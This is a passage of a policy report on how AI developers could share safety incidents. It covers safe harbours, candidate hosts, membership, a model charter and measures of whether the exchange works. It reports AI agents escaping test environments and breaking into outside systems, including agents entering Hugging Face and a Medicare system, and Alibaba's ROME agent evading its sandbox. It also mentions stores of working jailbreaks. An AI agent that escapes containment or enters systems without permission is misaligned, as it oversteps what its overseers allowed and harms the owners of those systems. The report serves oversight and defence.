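AI developers would face the same difficulty if they had to describe an event to a state regulator and also analyse it for an exchange. An AI law should name the protected documents and state that they never include mandatory reports. The aviation model needs more adjustment because its immunity suits individuals who rarely break rules. OpenAI's agents have been involved in many incidents, and if a regulator treated one incident as a violation, a five-year condition would deny the company protection for the rest.

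### Should AI developers get a safe harbour?

A safe harbour protects a party from specified penalties if it meets set conditions. The case for one is that a company that expects to be punished for a candid report will write a vague one or none at all, so it goes unpunished and the public doesn't learn from what happened. GovAI has proposed that governments pilot safe harbours for companies that come forward early, alongside compulsory reporting.

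A safe harbour can also protect companies that would have reported anyway. It may weaken deterrence, and injured people may lose evidence if a company moves its most damaging analysis into a protected channel. Immunity from penalties also gives companies little reason to report when the penalties are small. California's AI law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a leading developer. Protection in private lawsuits would probably be a stronger incentive, but it is also the protection most likely to hurt victims.

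A temporary, narrow pilot is therefore better than permanent immunity. It could begin with near misses, because they injure no one and so immunity would not deny anyone compensation. The illustrative clause below would have to be in a statute, since a contract among developers cannot bind courts or regulators.

> This clause applies when a developer reports to the exchange, within ten days of discovering it, an event that injured nobody and caused no serious damage. No regulator may use the report to fine the developer, and no party to a civil case may use the report, or the exchange's analysis of it, as evidence. Logs, emails, test results and other records that the developer made for any other purpose remain available to courts, regulators and affected people on the usual terms. A developer loses this protection if it caused the event deliberately or recklessly, falsified or destroyed records,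 or failed to promptly warn people it knew were in danger. A judge may release a report that contains evidence of a crime. Sending or receiving a report does not in itself create a duty to notify an authority, and it does not fulfil or postpone any duty that the event creates. A regulator may use a report to prevent serious harm, including by restricting a model, and must tell the developer which facts it relied on. This clause does not protect agreements to delay products, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or commercial plans. Members may identify an account only if they have evidence that someone has used it to cause or attempt serious harm. This clause expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

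If an agent escaped a test and its developer reported the escape within a week, other companies could read a frank account of the cause. The owner of any server the agent entered could still obtain the logs and sue. OpenAI's conduct in the Medicare case would not have qualified for protection, because the company waited weeks before warning Services Australia.

A developer that misses the ten-day limit has less reason to report afterward. Legislators could reduce this problem by keeping the ban on fines for late reports while allowing those reports to be used in civil cases, but the more protection late reports get, the less reason developers have to report on time. Lawyers would also argue over the meaning of "recklessly", and some companies would stay silent until courts had settled it.

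## Choosing the host, the members and the rules

The law can protect a report, but developers also have to trust the host that receives it. The host stores working jailbreaks, knows which company sent each one, and controls who reads them. A trade body, a government office and an independent non-profit would use those powers differently, so founders should choose the host before they settle the rules.

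*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The researchers interviewed senior experts to find candidate priorities, which 14 people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored at a workshop. Seven other experts rated how hard each priority would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance, difficulty and how much others were already doing.

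With so few people scoring, one or two could have changed the order of close results. Four of the authors work for companies that sell AI security products or services. They disclosed that some recommendations, including testing, auditing and controls on agents, could help their business. They did not list information sharing, so this conflict of interest probably did little to raise its rank. The ranking does not show who should run the exchange.

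### How the possible hosts compare

The table compares five kinds of host as of December 2026. An "independent exchange" is a non-profit that no single industry or government controls.

| Host | Developers' trust | Speed | Independence | Classified material | Power over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | High among members | Fast, since engineers know each other | Low | Only through cleared staff | Peer pressure and expulsion |
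| Government-run centre | Low since the Fable 5 shutdown | Slow to set up, fast in an emergency | High from companies, low from politicians | Full | Strong if the law allows it |
| Existing ISAC | Good among security teams | Quick to start | Moderate, since members pay for it | Through existing channels | Weak |
| Independent exchange | Unproven | Depends on its deadlines | Potentially high | None at first | Whatever the contract allows |
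| International body | Mixed | Slow | High from any one company | Very little | Almost none |

Some of these qualities conflict. Officials can read secret intelligence and order a company to act, but a company that fears such an order will tell them less. Engineers will talk freely to an industry body, but outsiders wonder what it is keeping from them.

### Industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum's six members have already signed an information-sharing agreement, so the Forum could expand its exchange sooner than a new organisation could start one. But its members control it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six people, one from each member company, at least four of whom worked in policy or external affairs. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and the Forum also works on standards and research.

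If the Forum's staff suspected a member of hiding incidents, they would need support from a board that includes that member. The Forum's executive director also testifies to Congress about laws that affect the members. The exchange would be easier to trust if it had its own directors and budget, even if it shared an office with the Forum.

Another candidate is the standards body that three of the members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning. OpenAI said on 15 September that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety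 incidents and certifying auditors.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The new body is modeled on FINRA but would lack an important part of that model, which is oversight by a federal regulator, in FINRA's case the Securities and Exchange Commission. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues that self-regulation can help with some narrow tasks but is no substitute for public oversight.

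The Standards Authority is only a possible host, since the companies are planning it as a standards body and have not set out its enforcement powers. If it could discipline developers, it would face the conflict between learning and punishment described earlier. INPO manages to combine learning with discipline, but its visiting teams can find what operators leave out. The Authority might do better to define what counts as an incident and let another organisation receive the reports.

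### A government centre or the existing ISACs

The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director to create an AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that a draft memo was still circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials had not yet decided how to balance government and industry leadership.

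Andersen also said that the government wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". In August more than 120 organisations proposed a group of their own, and the centre does not appear to have opened by December.

The White House has set up an AI task force, apparently without CISA. Experts are concerned that the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would make it clearer where the AI-ISAC belongs.

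On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). Such reports would cover attackers' activity, but not what developers have found in their own models.

The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre is unnecessary. It gives three main reasons. First, attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and nobody has created a separate ISAC for each of those. Second, officials can already send intelligence about AI threats to existing centres through trusted channels. Third, a centre that knows its sector can tailor advice to it.

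These points are persuasive when it comes to attackers who use AI, but they apply less well to dangers that developers find or cause themselves, such as a biological capability or an agent that leaves its test environment. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in keeping the work. Existing centres would be most useful for distribution. Once someone turns a developer's finding into advice for hospitals, for example, the health ISAC already knows whom to send it to.

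### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance has produced the most detailed plan for an independent exchange. The alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, though Microsoft and Amazon had contributed tools.

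Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that enters another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also have to report some near misses, and keep the prompts, tool calls and permissions as evidence. A developer that believed its agent was in a simulation would still have to report what the agent did.

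The table applies the draft's deadlines to the Medicare breach. It assumes that they would have run from 12 August, by which date OpenAI had documented the breach. The source for the 72-hour limit is Cybersecurity Dive.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | No fixed date |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | 15 August, if the agency counted as a customer |
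| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 18 August |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 11 September |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, so SAFE could have known about the breach more than three weeks before the agency did. Warning a victim who is not a customer is the most urgent step, but the duty to do so has no fixed deadline. A deadline set in hours would be safer.

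The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) emphasises learning over blame or enforcement, and promises that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers", which should reassure companies that fear a regulator will run the exchange. But the draft contains no safe harbour. Observers also would not be designated recipients, so SAFE would need separate government contacts to act on warnings.

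An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments. Until the leading developers join, the exchange will depend on victims and security companies for information about those developers' agents.

### An international pilot

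At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) outlines the steps. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and the information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. They would use the pilot to find practical difficulties before considering a wider system.

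Wong wants the shared information to include failures and near misses that businesses and governments encounter when they use the models. Developers may never hear of these. The first step, defining an AI "incident", will take work, since Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

As of December, this remains a proposal, and the channel for exchanging information has yet to be designed. An international body would be too slow to respond to a spreading jailbreak and could not make most developers contribute. It could still help countries compare incidents by giving them a common form. Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the practical work, which would avoid waiting for everyone to agree.

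The best long-term host is probably an independent non-profit, because neither a regulator nor the companies would control it. It could begin by taking over the Forum's agreement and staff contacts. The other candidate hosts could be partners. Government evaluators would receive findings about unreleased models directly, and ISACs would pass advice to their sectors. If the six companies refused to give up control, founders would do better to add independent directors to the Forum's exchange than to open a rival that no leading developer uses.

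### Who gets in

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three main conditions. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record of safety work, including published guidelines and a review process that can delay a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

Keeping the group small makes leaks less likely. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking something serious in a year, the chance of at least one such leak is about 6% with six members, 18% with 20, and 70% with 120. A small group of engineers can also get to know one another, which is difficult in an alliance the size of SAFE's.

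But Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and all start-ups and smaller companies are outside the Forum. The Forum's conditions make sense if membership implies approval of a company's safety work. They are a poor way to decide who receives warnings, because a developer without published safety guidelines may need warnings most. A start-up may also be unable to promise three years of funding.

**Staged admission** would let developers in before members fully trust them. An exchange could use three stages:

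1. A *contact* names a designated recipient, accepts the use restrictions and receives urgent warnings about its own models. This stage is free.
2. A *contributor* has passed a security check and returned test results on time for six months. It also receives collections of jailbreaks and the host's analysis.
3. A *full member* has done this for a year. It receives detailed accounts of failed tests and can vote.

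If a new participant turns out to be careless, the others have lost relatively little. But existing members could keep a competitor at the first stage for years, which would be unfair and might break antitrust law. The host's staff should therefore decide who advances, using published criteria, within 60 days and with written reasons. A refused company should be able to appeal to people who do not work for its competitors.

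Staging also means that newcomers arrive after others have written the rules. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, compares this with the history of internet names and addresses. The US government began handing their coordination to private organisations in 1998, and Accascina reckons the arrangement did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. Accascina argues that a pilot's founders will already have fixed the categories and working habits by the time it ends. Giving developers that are not yet full members a seat on the first board would partly address this problem.

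**Partial access** gives a participant some classes of information indefinitely, without promising more later. It suits Chinese developers because American companies regard them as a threat in one respect but face the same dangers as them in others. Just Security cites a White House official's statement that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable in developing its Kimi K3 model. American members will not send Moonshot the account patterns they use to detect distillation. Just Security also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that openly available models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, so Chinese developers may soon face risks that American ones face now.

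Chinese developers also have lessons to share. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, cited Alibaba's agent ROME in a reply to Accascina. A cloud firewall detected the agent's escape, but the training team first took it for an ordinary security incident. They traced it to ROME only by matching firewall records with training logs. Alibaba mentioned the escape in a much longer research paper, and the press did not notice it for months. A short alert could have prompted other developers to check their firewall records.

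An exchange could accept reports from Chinese developers and send them urgent warnings about their own models, perhaps through a national AI institute. It would withhold material on distillation and unreleased models. An American host would first need advice on export controls, and members may object that any warning reveals something about their methods. The two sides would probably share little at first, but it is hard to set up a working contact during an emergency.

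### Who decides what outsiders learn

Developers outside the exchange, users and researchers all depend on what the host publishes. Accascina, who once reported a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a private pilot, thinks the system works because NASA, which runs it, is public, has no power to punish, and sells nothing to the airlines. SAFE has no equivalent host. Its draft allows exceptions to publication for security, legal and investigative reasons, and a company's lawyer could probably find a legal reason to delay almost any embarrassing report.

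Accascina's remedy is to keep reports confidential but publish their lessons by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and flag dangers, but would not alone decide whether publication was safe. For example, the host could publish advice on isolating test environments without naming the developer whose agent escaped. A working jailbreak would stay private until the affected developers had fixed it.

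This requires someone who can overrule the members. An industry body could appoint a publication panel of outside researchers and former safety officials, who would see the reports under a confidentiality agreement. Even then, the panel could not release what companies never reported. Flores notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, while an AI exchange has no comparable way to observe what companies leave unreported. Accascina answered that SAFE would at least give the industry a common record.

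### Voting, money and security

Member companies hold all six votes on the Forum's present board, so the three planning the Standards Authority could block any decision that needs a majority. A board of nine with four developers would work better. Five votes would decide ordinary matters, such as publishing a lesson or suspending a member, so the five other directors could act without the developers. Changing the charter would take six votes, so at least one developer would have to agree. Companies could then rely on the promises under which they sent their reports.

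The five could include two independent safety researchers, a security specialist from a sector such as health, a representative of developers that are not yet full members, and an independent chair. Developers would elect their four directors from the full members. Directors should leave the room when the board discusses their own company.

**Funding** can give a company more influence than its vote does. Suppose the exchange costs $3 million a year, as much as the Forum's operating revenue in 2025, and one company pays half. By threatening to leave, that company could force the host to either give in to its demands or cut staff. If six companies pay equally, the host loses only $500,000 a year when one leaves. If they make three-year commitments, with two ending each year, only $1 million of the annual funding comes up for renewal at a time. A reserve of $3 million would cover the loss of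 both companies for three years.

Government money carries a similar risk. State and local governments share cyber warnings through a centre called the MS-ISAC. After changes in federal support for the centre, these governments have had to take more responsibility for their own defences, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, is now testing OpenAI's technology with them. Nothing suggests that this has given OpenAI control, but a host that handles reports about OpenAI's models should disclose such a partnership and let others assess those reports.

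The host's database would attract thieves because it would hold many working attacks in one place. The host should store senders' names separately from their reports, give each reader only the classes of information they need, and delete dangerous details when they are no longer useful. Some evidence can stay with the company that collected it. SAFE's draft would have members preserve credentials involved in an incident. Members should cancel any that still work before sending a copy. An outside team should try to break into the system every year.

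**Penalties for misuse** should increase with its seriousness. An engineer who opens the wrong file might lose access for a month. A company that trains a model on shared attack code should lose access to that class of information, pay damages set in the contract, and submit to an audit. Expulsion would follow deliberate or repeated misuse. The host should still send an expelled developer urgent warnings about that developer's models, with as little detail as possible.

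Exit rules also protect the other members. Without them, a company could join for a year, copy everything and leave. A company that leaves should remain bound to secrecy and delete shared material, except for the fixes it has already built in. Founders should also decide what happens to the database if the host closes, since an administrator might otherwise sell it with the host's other assets.

A further limit on amendments is that new confidentiality rules should apply only to later reports. If a developer sends an account of a failed test on the promise that regulators will not receive it, a later vote should not remove that promise. Members can more easily change the list of information they share, since adding a category does not expose anything already sent.

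### A short model charter

This charter is for an independent host with six founding developers. Its objective and permitted uses would come from a clause like the one drafted earlier for shared defence. The numbers are starting points.

| Subject | Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Host | An independent non-profit runs the exchange. It does not regulate, lobby or sell AI products. | Conflicting roles |
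| Entry | Any developer of a widely used model may become a contact. The host decides on promotion within 60 days and gives reasons. | Members shutting out competitors |
| Partial access | The board may limit a participant to named classes of information, and reviews the limit every year. | All-or-nothing decisions about risky participants |
| Board | Developers elect four of nine directors. Governments may send observers without a vote. | Control by companies or officials |
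| Decisions | Five votes settle ordinary matters. Directors do not vote on their own company. | One company protecting itself |
| Funding | No funder pays more than 20% of the budget. Members commit for three years, and the host builds a reserve worth one year's costs. | Threats to withdraw money |
| Data | The host keeps names apart from reports, records every access and pays for a yearly break-in test. | Theft and careless reading |
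| Publication | The host publishes lessons within 90 days. An outside panel may approve a delay of up to 90 days at a time and must record the reason. | Companies hiding embarrassing lessons |
| Misuse | A panel with no members' employees may suspend access, order an audit or award damages. The board may expel. | Unfair use by competitors |
| Exit | A member gives six months' notice, deletes shared material and stays bound by secrecy for five years. | Joining to copy and leave |
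| Closure | The host transfers its data to a successor that the board approves, or destroys it. | Sale or loss of dangerous material |
| Amendment | Six votes change the charter, and five change the categories of information. No change weakens confidentiality for earlier reports. | Broken promises and outdated rules |

The 20% limit works with six equal payers, but if two left, each of the remaining four would have to pay 25%. The host could reduce its budget, or use its reserve while it looked for other members or grants. Founders should put that choice in the charter, because a host short of money will be tempted to lift the limit for whichever company offers to pay.

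## Measuring whether the institution works

Even a host that follows its charter has to check whether its warnings reach the right people and change what they do. The number of items shared is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of this because it rises when members send more trivial reports and can fall when their models become harder to attack.

Members can also easily inflate a count of the items they share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. A member that ran such a search every month could share more items than all the other members combined while withholding an incident that embarrassed it.

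Public incident totals are also hard to interpret. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, or more reporting.

### Six better measures

| Measure | How to compute it each quarter | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the designated recipient | For each urgent item, count the hours from when the sender's staff confirm the finding to when the designated recipient confirms receipt, then take the median | Whether the recipient acts |
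| Items that changed a decision | Divide the items that led at least one recipient to report a specific change within 30 days by all items delivered | Exaggerated answers |
| Largest contributor's share | Divide the items from the biggest contributor by all items | Whether those items were any good |
| Silent members | Count the members that sent no items of their own | Whether they had anything to send |
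| Learned first from the press | Take all events within the exchange's scope that became public, and find the share that the host first heard of from the press | Events that stay secret |
| Departures | Count the members that left or gave notice | Members that stay but stop taking part |

The host should also record when each item was sent, to separate the sender's delay from its own. In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI sent its email. The host should list unacknowledged items separately, because they have no delivery time and leaving them out makes the median look better than it should.

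A changed decision might be a blocked prompt, a retrained filter or a rebuilt test environment. If a recipient doesn't answer, the host should assume that nothing changed. It should also ask for proof of a few claimed changes, chosen at random. The target share of items that change a decision should be well below 100%, because a warning is still worth sending if five developers check their models and find them safe. If every item changed a decision, the exchange would probably be discarding weak signals.

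It is not alarming if one member sends nothing for a quarter. If each honest developer has a useful item in 70% of months, as in the earlier example, it will have nothing to send in about 3% of quarters (0.3³). Among six such members, at least one will be silent in about 15% of quarters, but two or more will be silent in only about 1%. The host can also check whether a silent member is still returning its test results.

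The press measure is the only one of the six that compares the exchange's records with outside evidence. Its weakness is that nobody knows how many events never become public. In a 2026 review, the non-profit Partnership on AI found that the public still does not know how common serious AI incidents are.

### Telling one problem from another

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
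| More items, but a smaller share change decisions, and one member often dominates | Noise | Require more context, merge duplicates, limit automated feeds and tell senders which items were useless |
| Items are useful once the right person has them, but many arrive late or go unacknowledged | Misrouting | Correct the directory, name deputies, shorten the escalation times and give recipients more authority |
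| Fewer items, more silent members, more news from the press and, later, departures | Fading participation | Ask members why, then enforce the minimum duties, improve legal protection or return better analysis |
| Fewer items, but members still return test results and the press rarely hears first | Safer models, or fewer attacks | Nothing urgent, though members could consider whether new dangers need a category |

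When items are late, the host should find out where the delay occurred before blaming its contact directory. Updating the directory will not help if the delay comes before the member sends the item. Lawyers may be holding the item back, or engineers may be waiting until they can explain everything. In either case, the remedy is the short first notice described earlier.

Departures come too late to be a useful warning, as they did at Automated Indicator Sharing.

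### A quarterly scorecard

The figures in this example are invented. The exchange has six members.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent | 60 | 90 |
| Items that changed a decision | 24 (40%) | 18 (20%) |
| Items from the largest contributor | 15 (25%) | 63 (70%) |
| Silent members | 0 | 1 |
| Median time to the designated recipient | 17 hours | 19 hours |
| Learned first from the press | 1 of 5 events | 3 of 6 events |
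| Departures | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six members sent 27 items, down 40% from 45. The total count still rose by half because the largest contributor, developer A, had connected an automated monitoring system. Only 3 of A's 63 items changed a decision. A host that published only the total count would report a good quarter despite the drop in the other members' contributions.

Delivery is almost as fast as before, so misrouting is unlikely. The noise clearly comes from A, and the host can merge A's duplicates and agree on a limit.

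The drop among the other members is harder to interpret. Suppose they sent 45 items last quarter and 27 this quarter, but the number that changed a decision fell only from 18 to 15. They may have just stopped sending trivial reports. The press figure suggests that they are holding back, but the evidence is weak. Even if the press were still first on one in five events on average, it would be first on at least three of six about 10% of the time.

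The host should therefore look at the three events themselves. If the silent member's agents caused two of them, that member failed to report them, and the host can raise this with the chief executive. If the events happened at companies outside the exchange, the host should invite those companies to become contacts.

### Tests that do not wait for an incident

Serious incidents may be rare, so an exchange needs other ways to find out that a phone number is wrong. The easiest test is to call every designated recipient and deputy each quarter, both during the day and at night, and record how many answer within an hour. The host should also write to each member's public safety address from an unfamiliar account, as an outside researcher would. These checks show whether somebody responds, but not whether that person understands a warning or has the authority to act on it.

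**Drills** test more of the chain from warning to decision. The host might send a fictional warning that a member's agent has entered a hospital's network, then time each step until someone with authority to respond makes a decision. A few people at each organisation should know about the drill in advance and have a code word to stop it, so that nobody shuts down a real system or tells a reporter.

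This kind of drill doesn't test the sender, because the host writes the warning. In a second version, the host gives a member's engineers a fictional test result and asks them to get their own managers and lawyers to approve sharing it. That would have tested the part that took longest in the Medicare case. But a lawyer who quickly approves a fictional disclosure may still hold back a real one for weeks.

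There is little public evidence about drills at AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria and noted that Nvidia promises regular safety drills. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had held a full live emergency drill in the past year. OpenAI and Anthropic did not select that option and instead described or linked to their response plans. Even a good internal drill would not test whether a warning from one company reaches another.

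Outside review is the best check on whether members hold things back. Reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement, follow a sample of items from discovery to decision, and compare members' incident records with what those members shared. If reviewers draw 30 relevant records at random and all 30 were shared, they can be about 95% confident that members withheld no more than a tenth of all such records. Reviewers cannot find incidents that nobody recorded, and the public has to trust their summary.

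The reviewers also need the right to publish that summary. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. An exchange's charter should let members remove dangerous details from a review but not change its conclusions.

### What the public can see of the Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum has published the categories of information its members share, the permitted uses, and general statements that the exchange works, but almost nothing that would let an outsider compute the six measures.

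| Measure | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Time to the designated recipient | None |
| Items that changed a decision | A claim of "concrete safety and security improvements", without a number or an example |
| Largest contributor's share | None |
| Silent members | None, since the Forum has not said which companies shared |
| Learned first from the press | None |
| Departures | None of the six members left between March 2025 and June 2026 |

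The record on departures is mildly encouraging, but a company that shares no information loses little by staying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) divides spending into programmes and administration but gives no figures for the information exchange.

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum said it aimed to publish more updates and lessons from the exchange "over the coming months". Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates, and that brief is the latest. The Forum did release its scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, and in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* it promised to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Publishing the result would show whether members can rely on one another's severity ratings, but not whether they share their findings.

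Outside assessments cannot fill the gap. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. But only one of the ten indicators behind these grades covers incident reporting and sharing with peers. Others cover matters such as whether a company publishes its models' instructions and how it responds to proposed regulation.

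The index uses an identical paragraph about the Forum's exchange for all four Forum members it covers. According to that paragraph, the Forum reported successful sharing without detailing which firms took part or what they shared. The seven experts who assigned the grades were therefore given no evidence that could distinguish members that actively shared information from those that shared none.

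Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises to share information with peers and governments. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less, often because they wrote that they "may" share something or did not say with whom they would share it.

Such promises can change quickly. xAI wrote in its February 2025 policy that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it had changed "would" to "may". Anthropic's high score rests partly on a promise to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protection than its basic standard. The Future of Life Institute listed that promise in its 2025 index but not in July 2026, after Anthropic rewrote the policy.

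Promises are also a weak guide to what companies do. OpenAI scored 10% and told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Yet it belongs to the Forum's exchange and has published regular reports on misuse of its models since 2024. Neither assessment measured what companies share with one another in private.

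### The least the Forum could publish

The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about publishing mainly because details can help attackers. On its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, it warns that publications about AI and cyber threats can create "significant security risks and information hazards", and says experts review all such material before release.

This is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but not to withhold every statistic. The Forum's March 2025 scheme for biological safety tests sorts results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private. The Forum could sort information about the exchange in the same way. In testimony to Congress, Meserole also described joining the Forum in the belief that the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" for information about frontier AI.

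Some statistics do carry a risk. If a quarterly table showed one capability of concern after a year of none, rivals would know that somebody had found something. An exact response time would tell attackers how long a new jailbreak is likely to work. The Forum can avoid both problems by publishing once a year, combining the categories and giving ranges. A safe statement could be as short as this one, with invented figures:

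> All six members contributed this year, and none sent more than half the items. At least a quarter of the items led a recipient to change a safeguard, a test or a procedure. At least nine in ten urgent items reached a named person within a day. An outside reviewer checked a sample of records and agreed with these figures.

The Forum could add one example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, once every affected developer had repaired it. Publishing bad figures would embarrass the members, but it would not help anyone build a weapon.

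### When to revise the charter

Founders should decide in advance which results will require a review, because members can easily explain away a bad quarter. These thresholds are starting points.

| Trigger | What the board must consider |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a quarter of items change a decision for two quarters in a row | Narrower categories or more required fields |
| More than one in ten urgent items arrive late, or a drill fails | New recipients, deputies or escalation times, followed by another drill within 30 days |
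| Two members are silent in one quarter, or one member is silent for two | An outside check of their incident records |
| The press is first with half of all public events over a year | A wider scope, more participants or stronger legal protection |
| A member leaves | Changes that address its reasons, which the host should ask for in private |
| Two or more members send similar items that fit no category | A new category |
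| A law that protects sharing expires or changes | New limits on what members send |

A trigger should require the board to vote within 60 days, but it should not change the charter automatically. With six members and a handful of public events, some bad results will be due to chance, and the board may reasonably wait another quarter if it records why.

The charter should also require a vote at the end of the second year on whether to continue the exchange. If the host still cannot name a decision that changed because of a shared item, the members should move the work to another host or close the exchange, since a database of working attacks is dangerous to keep when nobody uses it.
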